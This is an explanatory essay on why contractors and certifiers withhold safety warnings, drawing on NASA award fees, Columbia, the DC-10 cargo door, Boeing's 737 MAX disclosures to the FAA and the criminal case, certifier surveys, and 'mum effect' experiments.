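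NASA tried to keep such incentives from competing with safety by requiring the company to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee. These gates can deny the fee to a company with a bad safety record, but they are less useful when an engineer only suspects a problem, because a suspicion that nobody reports does not appear in the record.

NASA weighted safety and quality differently on the other shuttle contracts, which Marshall Space Flight Center managed.

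| Contract | Contractor | Part of the award fee for safety or quality |
|---|---|---|
| Main engines | Boeing Rocketdyne | Less than 30% for safety and mission assurance |
| External tank production | Lockheed Martin | 70% for production quality |
| Solid rocket motors | ATK Thiokol | 50% for safety and mission assurance |

For the engine contract, NASA set the weights at the start of each half-year, so it could change them as its concerns changed. For the rocket motors, it offered no reward for beating the target cost, because officials feared that further staff cuts would make flights riskier. By 2003, the House committee's complaint about incentives for cost and schedule no longer applied to the motors, but the operations contract still rewarded savings.

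### How a failing mark disappeared

About a dozen NASA managers each scored the part of United Space Alliance's work they knew best. NASA weighted each score by that part's share of the budget. If the overall score was 60 or below, the company earned no award fee.

For April to September 2000, the manager for vehicle engineering gave the company a score of 60. The company's managers had supervised a major overhaul of the orbiter Columbia poorly, and its inspectors had missed corrosion. If vehicle engineering had been a separate contract, that score would have earned the company no award fee. But it counted for 22 percent of the combined score, which was 79 and earned the company more than $21 million. The other parts must have averaged about 84, so the 60 lowered the combined score by about 5 points and the fee by roughly $1.4 million.

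Over the first 12 periods, individual managers gave 24 scores below 80, but the final score never fell below 80. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's investigators suggested giving each manager a separate pool of money, so that a low score in one area would visibly reduce the fee. They did not expect this to change the total fee much.

Averaging has mixed effects on the willingness to report bad news. The company could admit a problem in one area without losing much, but a NASA manager could also do little to punish carelessness or reward candour. In this case the company received a low score for missing corrosion, so the contract did penalise it for failing to find a fault. If its inspectors had found the corrosion later and reported it, they would have revealed their earlier mistake.

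### Columbia

Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During the launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank and hit the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the damage and melted the wing's structure.

While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing analysed the strike. They wanted photographs of the wing, but the mission's managers did not obtain them. The engineers' analysis found no danger to the flight but rested on uncertain assumptions, and the summary that reached the managers left out most of that uncertainty. Like Thiokol's engineers, they had to show that the shuttle was unsafe before their superiors would act.

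The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) did not blame the fees for this. It found no evidence that combining the contracts under one company had by itself made the shuttle technically riskier, but it said that the transfer of NASA's responsibilities to the company had "created barriers to effective communication" in an already complicated programme. The investigators who studied the fees wrote that it was extremely difficult to connect the contract's structure with the accident. They thought only that combining so many activities might give the contractor conflicting priorities.

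The board was more worried about how NASA supervised the work. An advisory report in 1995 had called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less oversight. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, objected in a letter to President Clinton that year. Government and contractor engineers had been checking each other's work, and Garcia thought that removing the government engineers was the biggest threat to crews since Challenger. NASA's own shuttle staff nevertheless fell from 2,959 in 1995 to 1,718 in 2002. With fewer engineers, NASA was less likely to find problems itself, so the contractor had more to gain from staying silent, regardless of what the fees rewarded.

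The contract for Columbia's tank, which shed the foam, had no specific penalty for losing a shuttle. NASA started including such penalties in the tank contract after Challenger, but too late to cover that tank. In negotiating the earlier contract, Lockheed Martin had asked for considerably higher fees in exchange for accepting the penalty clause, and Marshall's negotiators decided the clause wasn't worth the price. The company might still have owed money under other terms if NASA had found it responsible. Even the newer contract put only $5 million or $10 million of fee at risk, depending on the kind of failure, so it could hardly have made it unprofitable to keep quiet about a fatal danger.

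### Later audits at NASA

NASA kept using award fees heavily. Its inspector general reported in a news release, published by SpaceNews, that $7.1 billion of the $15.1 billion NASA spent on contracts in fiscal year 2012 went to contracts with award-fee provisions. The inspector general criticised overly complicated formulas and a clause that disregarded earlier ratings when NASA judged the final product. The office's earlier audits had found award fees that did not follow NASA's policy.

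The final-product clause may have encouraged honesty more than the auditors' criticism suggests. If the last rating replaces all the earlier ones, a contractor that reports a fault early and loses fee for the delay can recover that fee by delivering a sound product. This resembles Levitt and Snyder's advice to pay by the final result. But the interim ratings lose most of their effect, and a contractor that successfully hides a fault until delivery is also paid in full.

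The Washington Times (2013) reported that NASA's inspector general identified $69.7 million in incorrect payments and questioned costs, and that NASA officials sharply disputed the findings. Those sums concern how NASA calculated and managed its fees, not whether contractors reported problems.

The same complaint arose over the Space Launch System, NASA's large rocket, and the Orion spacecraft that flies on it. In June 2019, SpaceNews reported that Boeing, the prime contractor for the rocket, and Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor for Orion, had received hundreds of millions of dollars in award fees although GAO expected further delays. GAO wanted NASA to use its upcoming negotiations with both companies to find fees that produced better results, and NASA responded unusually strongly.

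A dispute over the rocket's boosters suggests that a customer doesn't always control the fee as firmly as the rules imply. Northrop Grumman, which makes the boosters and now owns what was once Thiokol's business, challenged its award-fee payments, and NASA paid to settle the dispute. NASA OIG (2024) questioned $24.5 million of those payments and blamed inadequate procurement management. Marshall's procurement office had too few staff, and they lacked experience. A contractor that can successfully contest a fee has less to fear from the official who sets it, but an understaffed customer is also less able to notice what a contractor leaves out.

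### Do generous fees make it easier to report bad news?

The auditors compared fees with costs, delays and technical results. They did not compare what contractors' engineers believed with what the companies told the government, a comparison the Challenger inquiry could make. An overpaid contractor may therefore have been open about its problems. The Comanche's contractor, for example, may have reported every delay promptly to officials who sympathised and paid the fee anyway.

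If that happened often, generous fees may even have made contractors more willing to report problems. A contractor that expects 93 percent of its fee in a normal half-year, and knows that the customer hardly ever pays less than 70 percent, can admit a problem and still expect most of its fee. Rollover protected it further. On this view, some of what the auditors called waste also protected contractors that reported bad news, and the reforms removed part of that protection. The Defense Department did not defend its fees this way, however. Its officials valued rollover because it preserved their leverage over contractors.

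Such fees may well also encourage silence. Research that GAO reviewed found that many fee boards and deciding officials assumed the contractor should get the full amount unless they knew of specific instances of poor performance. A contractor that reports its own mistake therefore gives them a reason to reduce its fee. Where the criteria include responsiveness, a contractor can also protect its score by being pleasant to deal with, and an engineer who keeps raising an unwelcome doubt may not seem pleasant. This is close to Prendergast's model of yes-men.

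Award fees can also matter more to employees than to the company. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's investigators noted that Lockheed Martin's external tank contract included an award that paid each employee according to the fees the company earned. An engineer whose warning delayed a tank could therefore reduce pay for everyone in the plant, including the engineer. The award could also make workers more careful, since the company earned fees for successful flights too.

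The fee itself looks like a weak reason to hide a serious danger, because contractors usually lost only a few percentage points and could often recover them. Pressure to please the evaluator is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on large fee cuts and would be strongest where the same officials also influenced the next contract. High average fees fit both explanations equally well. An auditor could separate them by comparing the scores contractors received after reporting a problem themselves with those they received when the customer found it first. Fee boards keep much of the necessary paperwork, but GAO did not make this comparison in its 2005 audit.

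### The duty to disclose and the protection of employees

US law requires federal contractors to report some kinds of bad news even if this reduces their fees. Since 2008, the Federal Acquisition Regulation has required many contractors to tell the agency's inspector general when they have credible evidence of crimes involving fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery or illegal gifts in connection with the contract. They must also report violations of the False Claims Act. The government can bar a company from new contracts if one of its senior people knowingly fails to report any of these violations or a significant overpayment.

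This duty applies to a contractor that discovers a forged test certificate, or that has billed the government for inspections nobody carried out, but not to an engineer's honest doubt about whether a valve will stick. Thiokol's engineers had no crime to report on the eve of Challenger's launch, only a worry they couldn't quantify. The rule on overpayments also excludes progress payments, the kind of payment through which the Navy overpaid the A-12's contractors.

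A safety doubt can become a matter for disclosure if the company lies about it. A contractor that knows a part fails its specification, but certifies that it passes and bills for it, may have made a false claim. That gives the company a reason to avoid an outright lie, but vague wording such as "further review of valve performance" would seldom amount to one.

Employees have broader protection. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code forbids defence and NASA contractors and their subcontractors to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include gross mismanagement of a contract, violations of law related to it, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee only needs to believe reasonably that the information is evidence of such a danger. The statute covers reports to Congress, an inspector general,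 the government officials who oversee the contract, and people inside the company whose job includes dealing with misconduct. A similar law covers the contractors of most other agencies.

An engineer who warns that a particular seal is likely to fail in tomorrow's cold, and shows the damage from earlier flights, would have a fair claim to this protection. An engineer who says only that the data look odd and the team needs another month might not, because the danger is neither specific nor clearly substantial. Engineers often have to raise concerns at that early stage, when a problem costs the least to fix but is also hardest to prove.

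The statute also protects the employee only from the employer. It doesn't stop the agency from lowering the company's fee for the resulting delay or choosing another supplier next time. A company may therefore obey the law and still prefer that the engineer's concern had never reached the agency.

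## Aircraft certification: company records, prosecutions and staff surveys

Unlike the contractors in the earlier cases, an aircraft manufacturer has to report to a regulator as well as to its customers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. News of a danger may have to pass from a subcontractor to the manufacturer, from the manufacturer to the airlines that buy its aircraft, or from the manufacturer's employees to the FAA.

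The FAA isn't a customer like NASA or the Navy, so it can't cut a manufacturer's fee or give the next order to a rival. But it can delay a certificate or require changes that make the aircraft harder to sell, so a manufacturer that keeps a fault from the FAA is usually protecting its sales to airlines. The FAA also lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf. Unlike a contractor, which depends on the customer that receives its report, these employees depend on the company whose work they judge.

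### Convair and the DC-10's cargo door

In the early 1970s, Convair, a division of General Dynamics, supplied parts for McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 airliner as a subcontractor. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas later shared the A-12 contract.

A DC-10 cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Windsor, Ontario, but nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the accident in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973).

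Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, wrote an internal memo fifteen days later. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, a company blog post, quotes part of it. Applegate thought it "inevitable" that cargo doors would come open again within twenty years, and expected "this to usually result in the loss of the airplane". He also objected to a decision to replace the door's hydraulic latch mechanism with an electric one.

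Convair never sent the memo's warning to McDonnell Douglas. According to *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, Convair had to raise its concerns during the aircraft's design or pay for any changes needed later. By 1972 the factory was producing finished DC-10s, so Convair could have faced a large bill for altering them. MiGFlug adds that the fixes Applegate wanted, particularly to the cabin floor, would have meant grounding aircraft, and that there was an argument about which company would pay.

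The rule gave Convair a good reason to speak up early, but it made every new warning expensive after the design stage. Convair seems to have feared the repair bill more than losing its next contract, so a supplier can have a reason to stay silent even when it isn't worried about renewal.

On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door about ten minutes after leaving Paris, at about 11,000 feet according to the FAA. The sudden loss of pressure collapsed the cabin floor, and the plane crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

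It is uncertain whether Applegate's memo would have prevented the crash. McDonnell Douglas already knew from the 1970 test and the Windsor accident that the door could fail. After Windsor, the company opposed a mandatory order to improve the door and asked for less fundamental changes, according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*. The FAA accepted what Time called "a gentleman's agreement", which let the manufacturer fix the door in its own way and time. Company records listed all the recommended changes as made on the aircraft that later crashed, but workers had left out a critical one. A warning from Convair might have persuaded McDonnell Douglas to strengthen the floor, or it might only have started a dispute over the cost.

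### What Boeing promised airlines about the 737 MAX

The most detailed public account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and interviewing Boeing and FAA employees.

The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it unstable in some critical situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the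 nose down while the aircraft was flying normally, and push it down again after the pilots had pulled it up.

A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after its pilots had countered MCAS more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS had activated four times. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing sold the 737 to many airlines, so it didn't depend on any one of them the way Thiokol's motor business depended on NASA. But the airlines all had a similar interest in low training costs. Their pilots already flew the previous version of the 737, and simulator training for the MAX would take time and money. In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX. According to the House committee staff's report, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each aircraft it delivered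 to Southwest by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training.

Boeing had thus promised something that was the FAA's to decide, and it repeated the promise in its marketing. DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the House investigation, told colleagues that in 2014, years before the FAA decided the matter, Boeing was advertising the MAX as an aircraft that required no simulator training for pilots.

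The FAA's training evaluators doubted these claims. In a memo and emails from May 2015, published in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, they wrote that Boeing was telling customers computer-based training would be enough. They had reason to think it would not be, they wrote, and had been telling Boeing so for two years. Some airlines had also noticed that what Boeing told them did not match what they knew about the aircraft. They wanted an early answer on training because they would need time to get a simulator ready.

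The evaluators planned to test the question with pilots. Six who were qualified on the older 737 would fly a check in a simulator and then fly the MAX without training for it. Six others would take Boeing's course before flying the MAX. The evaluators' list of new systems that might require simulator training included electronically controlled spoilers and larger cockpit displays, but not MCAS. Unless the evaluators knew when MCAS activated and what it did, their test pilots might never encounter it.

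### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", so they decided to present it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. This is softening, and the minutes record the reason for it, which investigators seldom find in writing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did not show that anyone at the meeting had the Southwest discount in mind, but the discount depended on the training impact that the employees wanted to avoid.

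In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he described the outcome as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or the airlines about the test result, and no rule required it to.

In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. DeFazio and Larsen say that Boeing justified leaving MCAS out of the manual and the training by claiming that it worked only "way outside of the normal operating envelope". It activated inside that envelope on both flights that crashed.

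The committee's staff wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the redesign and the request, though the timing looks suspicious. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the redesign, told the staff that he did not know at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. If he was right, Boeing failed to pass bad news to its own chief project engineer before it failed to pass it to the FAA. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule, which rewarded him for speed much as an award fee can reward a contractor.

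Some engineers raised concerns inside the company. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered that he didn't think so, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the stabilizer badly out of position. The pilots in both crashes struggled against MCAS in this way. His answer reads more like a mistaken technical judgement than an attempt to hide something from the FAA.

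Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed what Boeing had told it about MCAS and concluded in an unfinished draft that Boeing had complied. The committee's staff took this to mean that the rules themselves were at fault. Federal prosecutors went further and accused Boeing of fraud.

### A broken alert and a warning from the factory

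The MAX's design also included a cockpit alert, AOA Disagree, to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The alert was standard equipment, but because of a software fault it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. More than 80 percent of the fleet therefore had no working alert. Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 without noticing the fault.

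Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after the MAX began carrying passengers. It decided to put off correcting the software until 2020, when it expected to introduce a larger version of the aircraft. It wrote a notice to airlines about the alert but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash, 14 months after the discovery, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

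These records show that Boeing knew of the fault and did not tell its customers. Its motive is harder to identify than for MCAS. Correcting the software would probably have cost much less than training pilots in simulators, and few airlines seem likely to have cancelled orders over one alert. Boeing may have thought the alert was unimportant. The company publicly blamed its software supplier, Collins Aerospace, which had wrongly believed Boeing had told the airlines. The head of the FAA later said that Boeing had been required to deliver aircraft with working alerts.

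The day before the crash, another Lion Air crew had the same trouble with the same aircraft and landed safely. A working alert on that flight might have led mechanics to the faulty sensor, although it would not have stopped MCAS.

In June 2018, Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the Boeing plant in Renton, Washington, that assembled the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that workers were exhausted and were bypassing established processes because of schedule pressure. He recommended pausing production. When he said in a meeting that the military would stop in such a situation, the programme head replied, by Pierson's account, that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to raise the production rate.

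The House report quotes a Seattle Times article from September 2018 in which managers ruled out a pause because it would hurt suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price. Customers' needs could thus work against safety even if no airline had asked Boeing to take a risk. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later testified that the company had added quality checks after hearing Pierson's concerns, but had not changed the production rate. The committee's staff found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash.

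### The criminal case through 2026

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to hold off prosecution if Boeing paid a settlement and did more to prevent fraud. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement.

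Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In May 2025, prosecutors dropped their demand for a guilty plea and proposed to withdraw the charge. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), they argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists what Boeing agreed to pay or invest:

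| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fund for the crash victims' families | $444.5 million |
| New fine | $243.6 million |
| Compliance, safety and quality programmes | $455 million |

O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He said the law did not let him refuse. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and had declined to rehear the case by 26 May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

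The criminal case against Boeing never reached a jury, and the company has not been convicted. Its willingness to plead guilty in 2024 makes the charge hard to discount, but companies also accept plea deals to avoid the risks of a trial. O'Connor said in 2023 that Boeing's crime might properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in US history. Paul Cassell, who represents many of the families, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. He also writes that the families proved in court that Boeing's lies had directly harmed the people on board. Boeing's lawyer told the Fifth Circuit that the company deeply regretted the crashes and had taken "extraordinary steps" to improve. He added that more than 60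 other families had supported the deal.

Under the simple reporting rule, a supplier has more to lose by keeping quiet if it expects investigators to find its internal records. Boeing's records did become public, and they cost the company a good deal of money. But investigators collected most of them only after the crashes, too late for the FAA to use them when deciding how to train pilots.

### Employees who certify for the FAA

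Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of an airliner manufacturer's employees to determine on the agency's behalf whether designs and parts meet the rules. Boeing has held this authority in its current form since 2009. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*, manufacturers' employees have routinely handled more than 90 percent of the certification work on large airliners for several decades.

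The manufacturer pays these certifiers, and many of them also work on its designs. Boeing described the problem in a 2016 slide presentation, which the U.S. House of Representatives published. The company used its senior engineers to develop cheaper ways of showing that a design met the rules. When such an engineer was also a certifier, Boeing warned, "lines are frequently blurred", because the same person might have to develop a proposal and then approve it. Boeing suggested giving one of the jobs to somebody else, or having certifiers report to managers outside the aircraft programme.

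A similar case appears in a Senate Commerce Committee report on whistleblowers. A man named Kucera had to test engines for the FAA while also being responsible for preparing General Electric engines to pass the same tests.

House investigators found several occasions on which certifiers at Boeing had not told the FAA something important:

- In 2013, a certifier agreed with the plan to avoid calling MCAS a new function.
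- Four certifiers knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.
- In 2016, a certifier raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and false sensor readings but did not take them to the FAA.
- In 2017, a certifier accepted the plan to leave the broken alert until 2020.

Not all of these people broke a rule. The certifier who raised concerns in 2016 may have believed the colleagues who said there was no danger. But the FAA needed certifiers to tell it about doubts as well as violations. None of these cases shows that fear of losing pay or a promotion kept the certifier quiet.

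### Boeing's survey of its certifiers

Boeing surveyed its certifiers about pressure in November 2016, while it was still certifying the MAX, and received 523 replies. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand the process for reporting undue pressure | 97% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
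| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting structure | 24% |
| I am confident the process will deal with the issue effectively | 82% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure | 29% |

The well-known 39 percent figure comes from a question in which Boeing asked employees whether they encountered situations where they perceived *potential* undue pressure. Reports have often made the question sound stronger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, for example, wrote that these employees believed they had experienced undue pressure. Among those who answered yes, 20 percent had met such a situation once, 65 percent a few times, 11 percent several times and 4 percent frequently. If 39 percent of all 523 answered yes, about eight people met such situations frequently.

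Boeing defined undue pressure broadly, to include threatening certifiers' salaries, looking for a certifier who would agree with management, and giving certifiers too little time to do their work. Many of the comments concerned workload and schedules. Respondents also said that the pressure often came from more senior managers, while their immediate managers tended to understand the problem. Some wanted the survey to offer a neutral answer, which suggests that they had to agree or disagree when they weren't sure.

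The results slide gives no response rate, so it doesn't show how well the 523 people represented the others. The survey also covered staff working on several airliners, as Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reported, and respondents named the 787 as an area of concern. The survey therefore can't show how many people felt pressure over the MAX in particular.

The FAA interviewed about 50 of Boeing's certifiers between August 2016 and January 2017, and undue pressure was one of the main subjects. According to Boeing's slides, the FAA found no case that the company had failed to deal with. This does not necessarily contradict the survey, since Boeing could have dealt with the pressure certifiers faced, and some respondents wrote that they handled such situations themselves. But certifiers who worried about the consequences of reporting pressure might also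 have hesitated to describe it to an FAA interviewer.

Asked about the survey, Muilenburg said that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. This was true, but it didn't address the concern of the 29 percent who were afraid to do so. He also testified that competitive pressure never took priority over safety at Boeing. The company's chief engineer, John Hamilton, said that Boeing trained managers in how to treat certifiers, and that the FAA had audited and agreed with the company's actions.

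A survey can reveal pressure that leaves no other record and whether staff are afraid to report it, but not whether the pressure changed a decision. A certifier may feel pressed and still refuse to approve a part, while another may approve a dangerous part without feeling any pressure. The 39 percent therefore measures how certifiers saw their working conditions, not how many unsafe designs they approved. The figure may also be skewed, because people with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey, and people who fear being identified may be less likely to answer one run by their employer.

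### Pressure inside the FAA

The FAA's own safety staff reported similar problems, although Boeing did not pay them. MITRE, a research organisation, surveyed them for the agency. The House committee's staff quote these results from a draft dated February 2020:

| View or reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Safety concerns will not be addressed | 49% |
| The FAA delegates too much certification work to industry | 43% |
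| Fear of retribution is one reason employees don't report safety issues | 34% |

Many respondents believed that the FAA's senior safety leaders cared too much about the business goals of the companies they regulated. AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business* describes complaints that companies went over inspectors' heads and that superiors then told the inspectors to find a solution that suited everyone. World of Aviation reported that one employee summed up the message as "Don't rock the boat with Boeing". The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, called it "completely unacceptable" that some employees lacked confidence that the agency took their safety concerns seriously, and promised a confidential reporting programme.

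The FAA's results have the same limits as Boeing's, and comparing their percentages would mean little because the two surveys asked different questions. But the FAA's results suggest that a company's pay is not the only source of pressure. An FAA engineer can lose the support of a superior who wants good relations with a large manufacturer, much as the A-12's officials wanted to keep their own programme going. If FAA staff replaced all of Boeing's certifiers, the people certifying its aircraft would no longer depend on a Boeing salary, but their superiors would not necessarily be more willing to hear bad news.

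### The case for delegation

Delegation is useful because the engineers who know a new design best usually work for the company that developed it. An FAA engineer would need time to learn as much and might still miss a danger that an insider would notice. Certifiers inside the company can also object early, before changing the design becomes expensive.

The FAA would also need many more people to take back all the certification work. If companies' employees do 90 percent of it, the FAA would have about ten times as much as it does now. This is only a rough guide to the staff required, because Aviation Week measured the share by counting documents. The FAA already had trouble deciding how many people it needed to supervise delegated work. In 2015, federal auditors criticised its staffing model for ignoring factors such as a company's size and a project's complexity.

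Supporters of delegation can also point out that air travel became much safer in the decades before the MAX, when companies did most of their own certification work. This doesn't prove that delegation caused the improvement, but it makes it hard to argue that delegation inevitably leads to unsafe aircraft. The FAA staff who evaluated pilot training were government employees, and they still didn't learn what MCAS could do, because Boeing didn't tell them. More government staff would help in such a case only if they could obtain the company's test results and understand them.

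### The 2020 law and the evidence since

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to give certifiers at the largest manufacturers advisers from its own staff. Boeing said in 2022 that each of its certifiers now had a named contact at the agency. The FAA also drafted guidance on how companies should detect and prevent interference with certifiers, including by surveying them every year. Boeing moved employees who did a lot of certification work into groups led by managers with regulatory experience.

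Two later surveys suggest that conditions improved. Boeing ran one itself in 2019 and hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, for the other in 2022. Aviation Week reported that each survey went to about 1,000 certifiers.

| Year | Response rate | Encountered pressure or interference | Worried about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not given | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | 60% | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | 71% | 13.9% | 24.1% |

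The fall in reported interference between 2019 and 2022 is large, but the surveys differed. Integrity Lab wrote new questions with the FAA's help, and employees may have answered an outside firm differently. Non-response could also have affected the result. In 2019, 40 percent of certifiers did not reply, so the true share who had met interference could have been between 24 and 64 percent. In 2022, it could have been between 10 and 39 percent. These ranges overlap, but even if none of those who didn't reply in 2019 had met interference, about half of those who didn't reply in 2022 would have to have met it for the share to have stayed the same. That seems unlikely, so interference probably did become less common, unless the new questions account for the difference.

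Fear of retaliation fell much less. In 2022, more certifiers worried about reporting interference than said they had encountered any. Some may have worried because of how Boeing had treated people in earlier years.

The law also required an independent review, which a panel of experts carried out between March 2023 and February 2024. The panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide layoffs. Certifiers and other employees also doubted that Boeing's systems for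 reporting safety concerns would protect them. The interviews let the panel explore problems that a questionnaire might miss, but much of this evidence was still self-reported.

SPEEA (2024), a union that represents Boeing engineers, alleged that two certifiers resisted heavy pressure from Boeing and then received performance reviews that damaged their careers. Both cases would fit the panel's concern about pay. Boeing sent the FAA a report on the matter but refused to show it to the union, which filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board. These are a union's allegations in a dispute with an employer, and the poor reviews may have had other causes.

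The FAA's enforcement record provides evidence that does not depend on surveys. Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency's Employee Survey Records* (2020) mentions two letters, from June 2019 and March 2020, in which the FAA told Boeing it was investigating potential undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations that it put undue pressure on certifiers at its 787 factory in South Carolina. In 2022, the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to certify its own work for three years instead of the usual five, and asked it to make sure that certifiers could raise concerns even when doing so threatened schedules or budgets.

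The number of cases may have risen because the new law led the FAA to look harder and employees to report more, rather than because pressure increased. Even so, the increase makes it hard to argue that the reforms had solved the problem. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, including interfering with the independence of safety officials.

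## Experiments on people who report to those who pay them

The inquiries and surveys can't show what a contractor would have reported if someone else had been paying it, because nobody can repeat the night before Challenger's launch with a different customer. Researchers have made similar comparisons elsewhere by watching people pass on good and bad news, changing who pays pollution auditors, and studying a credit-rating agency before and after it changed who paid its fees.

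### The mum effect

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have nothing to lose by it. Rosen and Tesser named this tendency the mum effect in 1970. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes one of Rosen and Tesser's first experiments. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home, either for good news or bad. The experimenters then left, apparently to look for that person. Soon afterward the missing participant, who was secretly working with the researchers, walked in.

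Thirty-five of the 36 people in this small sample said there was a message. When the news was good, 82 percent also said it was good. When it was bad, only 26 percent said so, although the recipient had asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

Almost nobody hid the message itself. Most participants left out only the part that would have worried the recipient.

In 1972, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague tested whether people's willingness to pass on news depended on who was listening. Each participant learned of good or bad news for one of two people who had shared a waiting room. When that person returned first, every participant with good news passed it on, but only half of those with bad news did. When the other person returned first, 85 percent of participants said that a call had come and whether the news was good or bad. A contractor's engineers may likewise find it easier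 to tell an outsider about a fault than to tell the programme office. But the outsider in the experiment could do nothing with the news, whereas an engineer who goes to an inspector general may anger both the customer and the employer.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment with postcards deliberately "lost" on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders sent back more of the cards with favourable messages, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. They had never met the recipients and didn't have to face them, so embarrassment in conversation can't be the only cause.

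### When the messenger depends on the recipient

None of these messengers needed anything from the person they were telling, so a contractor would probably still be somewhat reluctant to report bad news even if it had no contract renewal to protect. The experiments are relevant to contractors' dependence on their customers only if messengers become more reluctant when the recipient controls something they want.

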